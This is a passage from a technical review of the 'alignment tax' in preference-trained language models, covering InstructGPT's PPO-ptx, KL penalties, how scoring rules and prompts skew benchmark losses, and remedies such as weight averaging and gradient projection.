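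The first term of the divergence doesn't depend on the model, so raising $\log\pi(z)$ lowers the divergence. This divergence is averaged over text that people wrote, while PPO's penalty is averaged over text that the model writes. Under PPO's penalty, the model can therefore abandon a behavior completely and incur only a small penalty.

Suppose the starting model gives a bare one-phrase answer to some prompt 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning removes such answers while keeping the proportions among the others. Each remaining answer becomes 1/0.9 times as likely. The penalty is then 0.02 × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.002, on a scale where a lead of 1 in reward corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. But if one-phrase answers appear in the pretraining text, the penalty from the pretraining term has no upper limit, because their log-probability goes to minus infinity as the model's probability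 of giving them approaches zero.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself is critical. Their experiment supports this, but it changed both the text and the direction of the divergence at once. Penalizing drift from GPT-3 on web pages would have helped separate their effects, but they don't report trying it.

Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says the KL penalty was enough to counteract the alignment tax on benchmarks outside code and mathematics, such as those for reading comprehension and common sense. OpenAI, by contrast, found the penalty insufficient on reading comprehension. The Qwen researchers limit their finding to "this specific reward model", and a reward model that pulls the language model less far from its starting point would do less damage for the penalty to prevent. Outsiders can't tell which difference between the two setups mattered.

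Later experiments mostly support OpenAI's finding, though on other kinds of task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training vision-language models on five datasets in sequence. With a KL penalty on the current dataset, the models learned each new task less well and showed no consistent gain in final accuracy. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and attributed this to training on the model's own answers rather than to the KL penalty.

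Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, measured only on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. This seems to imply that holding the divergence down on customers' prompts should protect translation after all. But even if the divergence predicts forgetting across many training runs, it can stop doing so once training optimizes against it, because it can stay small on the penalized prompts while the model changes elsewhere. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the measure in *RL's Razor* also averages over the original model's answers, so it would register an abandoned behavior that PPO's penalty barely penalizes.

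### What the mix cost

Mixing in pretraining text didn't change contractors' preferences much on prompts that customers had written for InstructGPT. On prompts written for GPT-3, the larger models trained with the mix (PPO-ptx) did slightly worse than those trained with plain PPO. So the recovered scores didn't come from simply undoing the preference training.

Truthfulness declined more. TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, and the table shows the percentage of answers that automatic scoring rated both true and informative. The standard prompt includes six example questions with answers. The cautious prompt also tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.

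| Size | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | standard | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6B | standard | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175B | standard | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| 175B | cautious | 24.2 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

With the standard prompt, the largest PPO-ptx model lost 13% of PPO's gain over GPT-3 and the smallest lost 72%. With the cautious prompt, even the largest lost 79%. But with the cautious instruction and no solved questions, the largest PPO-ptx model beat PPO, 49.4 to 38.2. Automatic scoring exaggerated PPO's gains, so it may also exaggerate the loss from mixing in pretraining text. Human raters found the smallest PPO-ptx model slightly less truthful and informative than GPT-3, and it was the only PPO or PPO-ptx model to fall short on that measure.

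We would expect this kind of loss from the objective. Web text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, and the pretraining term rewards the model for predicting them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering the mixed-in pretraining text to reduce harmful output. Filtering might also reduce this loss, but it would have to remove false statements as well as offensive ones, which is much harder to automate.

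Mixing in pretraining text also requires the base model's training data, or something close to it. OpenAI had this data for GPT-3, but someone who downloads a model's weights usually doesn't have the text it was trained on.

### Later use

For about two years, researchers copied the method fairly directly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) presents a PPO recipe with a pretraining loss, citing InstructGPT and the alignment tax. The *Qwen Technical Report* describes a "pretrained gradient" for the same purpose. Consistent with OpenAI's experience, it says that the method needs far more pretraining data than PPO data to work, that too small a coefficient barely reduces the tax, and that too large a one interferes with learning from the reward model.

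The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also follows InstructGPT but uses much less text. Its pretraining data is about half the volume of its PPO data, with a coefficient of 0.5. That should be too little text according to the Qwen researchers' advice. The coefficient can't be compared with InstructGPT's 27.8, since it depends on how each team scales rewards and averages over tokens, but the large difference in the amount of text suggests that nobody had found a generally correct setting.

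From 2024, the added term was increasingly computed on data other than pretraining text. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a next-token loss, used alongside the KL penalty, that is meant to preserve the abilities of the SFT model rather than those of the base model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps OpenAI's name for the term, PTX, but computes it on the fine-tuning examples because the original pretraining data was unavailable. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) applies a similar loss to a reasoning model's own correct answers to guard against reward hacking (getting high scores in unintended ways). These variants may stabilize training, but without web text they don't directly protect the abilities that only web text exercises, which OpenAI's version was meant to preserve.

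The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes adding a "PTX loss" to reinforcement learning, computed on high-quality samples that the team selected by hand. Moonshot says this substantially improved generalization across domains, but its description of the loss gives no figures. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), published half a year later, gives a reinforcement learning objective for the next model that penalizes drift from the model's previous version and has no PTX term. Moonshot may have kept such a loss without mentioning it. If it dropped the loss, that would fit a pattern Lambert describes, in which developers add a regularizer for one model and drop it in the next. He writes that most RLHF implementations rely on the KL penalty as of 2026.

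Mixing in old data, known as replay, remains common at other stages of training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defense against forgetting, and reports a finding by Kotha and Liang that replaying generic pretraining text during fine-tuning can improve performance on the new task as well as protect the old ones. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a set of Arabic-centered models for which a quarter of the tokens in supervised fine-tuning come from mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, with rewards from automatic checks. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replaying some of the original model's post-training data together with text generated by that model.

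*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining text greatly reduces forgetting during fine-tuning, and that text written by the model itself works as well, so the original data may not be needed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) discusses model merging, one of the remedies that need no old text.

The published recipes of 2025 and 2026 keep the idea behind PPO-ptx but seldom its original form, which mixed randomly chosen pretraining text into preference training. The evidence is patchy, since the companies with the strongest models publish little about their training data. In the nearest recent equivalent, Song and colleagues trained a small, 124-million-parameter model on pretraining text, worked solutions to puzzles and its own successful answers, with the sources overlapping. They found that such mixing can preserve broader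 abilities, but that choosing the proportions means trading retention against performance on the puzzles. Their rewards came from checking puzzle answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix would still be worthwhile in training on human preferences.

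## How prompts and scoring rules change the measured loss

A model can score lower on DROP because it reads or counts less well, or because it now writes a sentence where the scoring program requires a number. PPO-ptx mixes web text into training, which could fix either problem, because web pages give the model practice at reading and also contain many short answers. The recovery under PPO-ptx therefore doesn't show why plain PPO scored lower.

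Ouyang and colleagues don't separate the two effects. For each reading and translation test, they report one score per model and prompt, computed by one rule, with no human ratings of the answers.

### How OpenAI scored written answers

OpenAI ran every model at temperature zero, so the model always chose its most probable next token. This removes sampling noise, but it can turn a small change in the model into a large change in the score. If an answer can start with either a bare number or a full sentence, and training lowers the probability of the number from 51% to 49%, the output switches to the sentence. OpenAI cut each output at the first line break and compared the text before it with a short reference, using F1 for the reading tests and BLEU for translation.

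The line-break rule helps GPT-3, which may write another question after its answer. It doesn't remove extra words on the same line as the answer, and it cuts off an answer that follows an introductory line. The prompts also didn't ask for short answers. The only instruction in DROP's prompt is to answer each question using information in the passage, so a full-sentence answer complies with it.

In an invented example, a passage says that a lighthouse opened on 4 May 1871, the question is when it opened, and the reference answer is "4 May 1871". The scorer ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, as is usual for F1.

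| Answer | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 1871 | yes | 1.00 |
| According to the passage, the lighthouse opened on 4 May 1871. | yes | 0.50 |
| 4 May 1817 | no | 0.67 |
| "Here is the answer:", then the date on a new line | yes | 0.00 |

The full sentence has nine words that count toward the score, and three of them are in the reference, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. The wrong date scores higher because two of its three words match.

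More generally, if an answer contains all $n$ words of the reference and $k$ others, then

$$F_1=\frac{2n}{2n+k}$$

When a DROP question has a one-word reference answer, adding two words to a correct answer halves its score. Most DROP answers are numbers, and the largest model's zero-shot score fell by slightly more than half. If GPT-3 answered with bare numbers and PPO typically added two words, PPO could have got the same questions right as GPT-3 and still shown nearly all of that loss. Worked examples show the model the expected form of an answer. They raised PPO's DROP score by 15 points and GPT-3's by only 8, which fits this explanation.

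On SQuADv2's unanswerable questions, a model can decline correctly and still lose points for its wording. "The passage does not say" shares only the word "not" with the expected answer, "Not in background", so it would score 0.29 on word overlap and 0 under a rule that accepts only the exact phrase. Such rewording might explain why PPO scored like a model that hardly ever declines. This is only a guess, but readers could check it against the answers OpenAI released.

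The Winograd test uses a more lenient scoring rule. The model writes a noun, and the program checks whether the output contains the target or the target contains the output. Extra words therefore don't lower the score unless they also include the wrong noun, so the 14-point few-shot drop on this small test is modest evidence of a real loss.

### Correct answers that word overlap misses

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) measured how much such scoring rules can understate accuracy. They gave 301 factual questions, with no passages to consult, to text-davinci-003, the later OpenAI model trained with PPO. Two of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

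| Prompt | Exact match | F1 | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| 64 worked examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |

The examples raised the F1 score by 23 points but the human-judged score by only about four, so they mostly changed how the answers were worded. Even with 64 examples, F1 was still 25 points below the human score, so OpenAI's few-shot reading tests, which added only a handful of passages, can't rule out a format effect.

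Exact-match scoring also penalized some systems more than others. When people rather than an exact-match program marked the answers, text-davinci-003 gained 42 points with examples in its prompt and 59 without, while ten other question-answering systems gained between 13 and 22. Kamalloo and colleagues didn't test a base model, so their results don't measure the alignment tax.

To find how much of a tax comes from format, a researcher can mark the same outputs twice, once with the strict rule and once with a rule that accepts any clearly stated right answer. Call the difference between the two scores the missed credit. Then

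$$\text{strict tax}=\text{tolerant tax}+\big(\text{missed}_{\text{trained}}-\text{missed}_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Marking right answers as wrong has a significant effect on the measured loss only if it happens at different rates for the two models. A rule that marks 10% of each model's right answers as wrong lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them almost unchanged.

### A preference-trained model marked twice

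Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, did this for a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, like the reward model in InstructGPT, but it adjusts the language model directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Write $\ell(y)$ for the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer, and $\ell_0(y)$ for the same quantity before DPO. The margin for a pair is

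$$m=0.5\,\Big[\big(\ell(y_w)-\ell_0(y_w)\big)-\big(\ell(y_l)-\ell_0(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma(m)-0.5\,\ell(y_w)$$

The first term widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers. The second, a retention term, keeps the preferred answers probable. It resembles the extra term in PPO-ptx, except that its text comes from the preference data rather than the pretraining data.

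The model was Qwen3.5-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, which Yuan had already fine-tuned on 862 examples about company filings with the US financial regulator. DPO then used 549 pairs. In 378 of them the preferred answer was a long analysis of roughly 200 words, and the rejected one was a shorter version without its figures and dates. In the other 171, the two answers differed only in which software tool they called. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each result on three tasks of 160 items:

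- **Extraction:** return a company's ticker symbol, the section of the filing and the date as structured data.
- **JSON calls:** write a correctly formatted call to the right tool.
- **Routing:** reply with one of five fixed labels that say what kind of request the user has made.

About halfway through training, the same outputs averaged 0.616 for extraction accuracy under strict matching and 0.988 when the scorer accepted equivalent forms. In the first run, 69 of the 72 answers that strict matching rejected differed from the key only in omitting the word "Item", as in "7A" for "Item 7A". Such variants fell from 37% of answers to 9% by the end of training, so strict matching would have shown accuracy collapsing and then recovering, even though the model extracted the right facts throughout.

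The tolerant rule didn't remove the tax everywhere. From the start of DPO to the end, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval, runs | 90% interval, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

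Format errors explain only part of the routing loss. At the end of training, 10.6% of outputs didn't start with a valid label, and 25.8% gave a valid label that was wrong. At the midpoint, when format errors were most common, the model typically made up a label in the same style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Counting every format error as correct would raise final accuracy to about 74%, still nearly 20 points below where it started. The JSON losses are mostly real errors too. Across the eight runs, the model got 45 calls wrong that it had got right before. Of these, 35 named the wrong company and only three broke the format.

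The model may still have been able to tell the requests apart even though it labeled them wrongly. A few worked examples might have restored the right labels, but Yuan didn't try them. Still, anyone using the model with that prompt would have received worse answers, not just differently worded ones.

### Equivalence testing

The extraction result supports a stronger claim than "no significant difference". An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a change of exactly zero. If they don't, the change may be small, or the sample may have been too small to detect a large one. For example, InstructGPT's zero-shot score on the Winograd test dropped by six questions out of 104. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 90% interval runs from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 16, which is too wide to conclude that the skill survived.

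Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that performance was preserved. The researcher first chooses the largest change too small to matter, which Yuan set at five points, or eight of the 160 items. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of five points or more and the other to rule out a gain of that size. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. A small, noisy study has a wide interval and fails, so the researcher can't demonstrate preservation by collecting too little data.

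To account for variation across training runs and test items, Yuan required an interval over each to stay within five points, and also required at least seven of the eight individual runs to do so. Extraction met all three conditions. JSON calls narrowly failed because the interval over items reaches −5.31. That interval excludes zero, so there was very probably a loss, but it is unclear whether the loss was smaller than five points. JSON calls would have passed with a six-point limit, and Yuan acknowledges that the choice of five was a judgment.

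Choosing the limit and the scoring rule after seeing the results would defeat the purpose. Yuan found the "Item 1" problem in a pilot, then set the rule before running six of the eight seeds; the other two repeated the pilot. The dates in the project's records support this, but no outside party timestamped the records.

The study is narrow because it covers one small model and training changed only 0.034% of its parameters. Other language models wrote most of the training data, and the preferred answers were easy to tell from the rejected ones. At least half of the extraction items share a company and filing section with the preference data, so familiarity may have helped preserve that skill. The baseline is already a fine-tuned model, so the figures leave out any loss from the earlier fine-tuning. Every run included the retention term, so its effect is unknown.

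DPO can also change the form of answers in larger models. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models trained to reason in Cantonese. When they were told to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter, the share of answers that did so fell from 99% to 70% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 10% after DPO. The developers blame their preference data, in which the preferred answer always had to be longer. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3% to 77.4%, which they attribute to 29 answers that didn't start with an option letter. But the lower score still means 65 correct answers, and only 55 answers started with a letter. The scoring program must have found the right letter in at least ten of the others, so the size of the format effect is unclear.

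### Rescoring base models and their successors

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base models with the finished chat models built from them. On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the chat version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model under the standard grading program (78.0 against 88.8). Under a second program, Math-Verify, the gap was 0.8 points (84.4 against 85.2). Math-Verify wasn't simply more lenient, since it raised the chat model's score but lowered the base model's. For Llama 3 70B, switching to Math-Verify halved the chat model's advantage from 7.2 points to 3.6.

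Prompts mattered even more on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 32.7 points below its base model without worked examples, but only 3.9 points below with eight. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that chat models rely on particular prompting patterns. Answers the grader couldn't parse would produce the same result, and their comparison of graders doesn't rule this out because it covers only Math-500.

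The comparison also generated answers differently for base and chat models. A model got credit if any of 20 attempts was right, but the base models started their attempts from different likely first tokens, while the chat models sampled at random. This may have made the base models' attempts more varied, giving them an advantage unrelated to training.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, kept the prompts and outputs the same and changed only the program that finds the answer. The trained models had learned by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, mostly mathematics, so this isn't preference training, and the question was about gains instead of losses. The arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed. The base models tended to state an answer in a sentence, while the trained ones more often put it in a box, a LaTeX command that mathematicians use to frame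 a result. On the same outputs for 500 science questions, four kinds of program gave four different effects of training on one 7-billion-parameter model:

| Where the program looks | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| only in the box | +30.6 |
| in the box or in a clearly stated sentence (Lyu's own program) | +9.8 |
| in the box, then for letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 |
| only on a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

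Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, 82% of the average gain disappeared under Lyu's program. The figure was 77% when independent language models read the answers, though no person read them. But on a 32-billion-parameter pair only about 2% disappeared, because that base model already boxed its answers when asked. So readers have no standard correction to apply to other published scores, including InstructGPT's.

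Some gains remain after rescoring. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes scoring outputs with both a strict and a relaxed program, and reports substantial improvement beyond what better formatting could explain.

Ouyang and colleagues reported the tax as a loss between a base model and a preference-trained one, and none of this rescoring isolates that loss. Yuan starts from a fine-tuned model, Munjal and colleagues test chat models whose developers combined several kinds of training, and Lyu studies a different kind of reinforcement learning.

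### Choosing a fair prompt and rule

A more tolerant scoring rule can still be unfair, because it may give credit to bad answers. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) points out that recall, unlike F1, doesn't penalize a long answer that contains the reference. But recall would also give full marks to an answer that lists every date in the passage when the question asks for only one. When Kamalloo and colleagues had a language model mark text-davinci-003's zero-shot answers, it accepted 30 that contained made-up information and that people had rejected.

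Scoring programs that search the whole output for an answer can make a modified model look better or worse than it is. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option a model mentioned. If a model gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong, the scorer took its answer from the explanation. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model, which wrote less, a false advantage of 29.8 points. *vSkipper* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up models by skipping layers, reports that two standard scoring rules for GSM8K gave opposite results for a modified model. The looser rule, which took the last number in the output, scored the model 5.5 points below its base. The modified model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%", and the rule counted that number as the answer. The stricter rule scored the modified model 5.3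 points above its base because it rejected a fifth of the base model's outputs over their format.

Matching the prompts raises a similar difficulty. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gives base and chat models identical text to complete, but acknowledges that this could be unfair to chat models, which have learned to answer requests. *ListQA* (2026) gives worked examples only to the base models, because without them a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it misunderstood the format. This probably gives each model a better chance to show what it knows, but the comparison then includes the effect of the examples as well as that of training. Reporting results for both models with both kinds of prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, at least shows how much depends on the choice.

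Multiple-choice scoring by probability can depend heavily on the prompt too. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 the same science questions in 12 wordings. When they compared the probabilities of the options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%. When the model wrote an answer and another language model judged it, accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. OpenAI used a single wording for InstructGPT's HellaSwag test, so some of that loss of three to four points could also come from the prompt. The risk is probably smaller there, because HellaSwag's options are ordinary continuations of a text, similar to what a language model predicts in pretraining.

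## Why scores fall, and the remedies each explanation suggests

Changes in wording can't explain every lost point. Yuan's model often gave a valid label that was wrong, and InstructGPT lost points on HellaSwag, which didn't require it to write an answer. Researchers have offered several explanations of how preference training could damage abilities it doesn't target, and each suggests a remedy. A remedy's success is only limited evidence for the explanation behind it, because most of these remedies keep the model closer to its starting point, which tends to restore old scores (and old answer formats) whatever caused the loss.

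### Forgetting and weight averaging

The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training for one skill overwrites parameters that another skill needs.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for forgetting in a setup like InstructGPT's. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on chatbot conversations, then trained it on a public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested reading with SQuAD and DROP, translation with French sentences from WMT 2014, and what they call common sense with four multiple-choice tests (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA). Their baseline is the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the tax they measured excludes any damage from that stage.

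Most of their experiments used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each round, the model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the model is fine-tuned on those picks. Over ten rounds, the reward rose while reading and translation scores kept falling. Common-sense scores rose before they fell, so the tax on those tests was negative early in training, which simple forgetting doesn't predict.

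Lin and colleagues then compared ways of limiting the loss, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, penalizing changes to the output probabilities, and LoRA, which restricts training to a small set of added parameters. All of them saved points on the tests and all of them cost reward. The best trade-off, with few exceptions, came from averaging the model's weights before and after preference training:

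$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF, $\theta$ is the model after it, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If a weight went from 0.50 to 0.60, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 sets it to 0.52. This needs no further training, so a developer can try several values with little compute. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2 and report that it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. That would be surprising, because it would mean that the first fifth of the change in weights brings most of the reward and the rest mainly lowers benchmark scores.

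They also tried a different ratio for each part of the network. They split the 26 layers into three blocks and gave block $k$ its own ratio $\alpha_k$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}^{[k]}=(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]}+\alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]},\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3)=\alpha$$

Fixing the mean of the three ratios keeps the overall amount of averaging comparable. The ratios were chosen to make about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model as probable as possible. Using three ratios gave a better trade-off than using one, whether the training used rejection sampling, PPO or DPO. Splitting the network into six or nine blocks did slightly worse than three, probably because the extra ratios let the search overfit to the reward.

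Averaging only the lowest block raised both the test scores and the reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that the low layers handle features that all tasks share, such as word meanings, and that the two versions fail in different places, so the average is more reliable than either. Their proof covers a simple classifier rather than a language model. But if averaging can improve a model in this way, a higher score after averaging doesn't necessarily mean the model has recovered a forgotten skill.

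The three-block version also helped two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, which other developers had trained with DPO. The win rate is against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Version | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | original | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
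| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | original | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

These gains are small. The larger rise in win rate amounts to about ten of the benchmark's 805 prompts, which could be chance. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before DPO, so it doesn't show what share of the tax was removed by averaging.

Because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public, Lin and colleagues could also test replay, the idea behind PPO-ptx. Even with four times as many replayed tokens as alignment tokens, replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation. They attribute this to the small share of the pretraining data that replay can cover. By their figures, replay covered 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 0.13%, although the paper gives lower percentages. InstructGPT's mix may have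 reached about 1% of GPT-3's training tokens, so this experiment didn't test replay at the scale OpenAI used.

Lin and colleagues scored reading with F1 and translation with BLEU, which both measure word overlap with reference answers. Part of the improvement from weight averaging may therefore come from the model returning to its earlier style of answer.

### Conflicting gradients

Forgetting is a broad explanation that leaves open which updates lower scores. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on updates that improve safety but worsen general ability. They propose removing the part of each update that conflicts with general ability, though they don't claim that such conflicts cause the whole tax.

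A model with two parameters can illustrate how orthogonal projection protects general ability during safety training. Training lowers a loss by stepping against its gradient. Suppose the loss on general tasks has gradient (0, 1), so only the second parameter affects it, and the loss on safety examples has gradient (2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, ordinary safety training changes the parameters by (−0.2, +0.1), which lowers the safety loss by about 0.1 × (2² + 1²) = 0.5 and raises the general loss by 0.1. Orthogonal projection removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general one, leaving (2, 0). The step becomes (−0.2, 0), which lowers the safety loss by 0.4, a fifth less than before, and leaves the general loss unchanged.

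A real model has billions of parameters and more than one ability to protect. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients, the projected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g=g-UU^{\top}g$$

Sun and colleagues estimated two such directions, one from a helpfulness dataset and one from a truthfulness dataset. For each, 100 to 200 examples were enough. They recomputed the directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT, because the gradients change as the model does.

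The protection holds only for small steps and only for abilities that the reference data represents. The method also removes the overlap regardless of its sign, so it can block a negative tax as well as a positive one. If the safety gradient in the example had been (2, 1), ordinary training would have improved both losses, and the projection would have removed the improvement on general tasks.

Sun and colleagues applied it to two finished chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 safety examples. These are the scores after SFT followed by DPO:

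| Test | Qwen, start | Ordinary | Projected | Llama, start | Ordinary | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| AdvGLUE (deliberately altered text) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
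| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

On IFEval, the projection recovered nearly all of Qwen's loss and 60% of Llama's, but it also made Llama somewhat less safe. The headline "average gain" rises from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. It is a poor summary because it averages the relative changes on ten tests, four of them about safety, so a test with a tiny starting score can dominate the average. Qwen's SimpleQA accuracy rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, and this accounts for about 86% of the improvement in its average gain. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than all of the improvement.

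The method's success also does not establish that conflict was the cause, though a test with DPO on Qwen gives the idea some support. SimpleQA accuracy fell from 3.33% to 1.57% without projection, to 1.94% when only the helpfulness direction was protected, and to 3.17% when only the truthfulness direction was protected. Protection seems to work best when the reference data matches the ability. However, projection also raised the model's StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6. Deleting part of the safety gradient can only slow the immediate fall in the safety loss, so some other effect of the projection must have helped.

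Sun and colleagues compared their projection method with weight averaging, among other methods. On Qwen, projection did better on both IFEval and WildChat. On Llama, averaging kept more of the IFEval score (62.1 against 57.7) but less of the safety gain on WildChat (36.0 against 45.8). Projection lengthened an SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took just over four hours. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and one Llama model with 8 billion, and left larger models to future work.

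*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu et al., 2026) uses a similar projection in reinforcement learning for safety. It reports no loss of accuracy on general tasks, including mathematics and code. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes the same results as a loss of under 1% on most benchmarks, with mathematics and coding as exceptions, and offers a theory of why some abilities might suffer more than others.

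### The tax as an angle

Young's theory concerns a model's representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it reads a text. It assumes that safety corresponds to a direction $v$ in the space of these lists, and that each ability corresponds to a direction as well. Together the abilities span a capability subspace $C$. The tax rate is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies inside that subspace:

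$$\tau=\lVert P_C\,v\rVert^2$$

$P_C$ is the projection onto $C$, and $v$ has length 1, so $\tau$ runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). For a single ability at an angle $\varphi$ to safety, $\tau=\cos^2\varphi$. If training can shift a representation by at most a distance $B$, the largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ available for a given change in ability $\Delta_C$ is

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

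At an angle of 60°, the tax rate is 0.25. A developer could keep the ability constant ($\Delta_C = 0$) and still get a safety gain of $0.87B$, which is 87% of the greatest possible gain. On this account, weight averaging is good but not optimal, because it moves in a straight line between two models while the best trade-offs lie on a curve.

Squaring removes the sign from Young's tax rate, so the rate doesn't show whether safety training raises or lowers an ability, and Young doesn't resolve this problem. If training moves the full distance $B$ along the safety direction, the ability rises by $0.5B$ at 60° and falls by $0.5B$ at 120°, yet the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. With complete overlap, $\varphi=0$, the equation reduces to $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$, so safety and ability rise together. Young says that any safety gain then requires a loss of ability, which is true only when the directions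 are opposite. The tax rate therefore measures how closely safety and an ability are tied, but predicting a tax or a bonus also requires the sign. Young does include a case in which improving an ability helps safety, but the name "tax rate" obscures it.

The theory also predicts that some of the overlap between skills shrinks as models get wider. Some overlap is permanent because two skills share the same knowledge. Young's example is persuasive writing and manipulation, which both require a model of what the reader believes. Other overlap is accidental, caused by packing many features into limited space, and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the representation. GPT-3's width grows from 2,048 at 1.3 billion parameters to 12,288 at 175 billion, so the accidental part should fall to about a sixth, but InstructGPT's losses on zero-shot SQuADv2 roughly tripled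 over that range. This gives the theory no support, though it doesn't refute it, since the largest model may have moved further and its training differed in other ways.

Young reports no experiments and says that the theory's agreement with earlier findings isn't evidence for it. A useful test would measure the angles before training and check whether they predict which scores fall. *SafeSteer* (2026) comes closer to testing this, though in a weaker form and with another method of safety training. On Llama models, the last-layer representations of 300 general prompts barely moved when plotted in two dimensions. The plot wouldn't show a shift outside those two dimensions, and it covers only the prompts, before the model has written anything.

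### Preference pairs that do more damage

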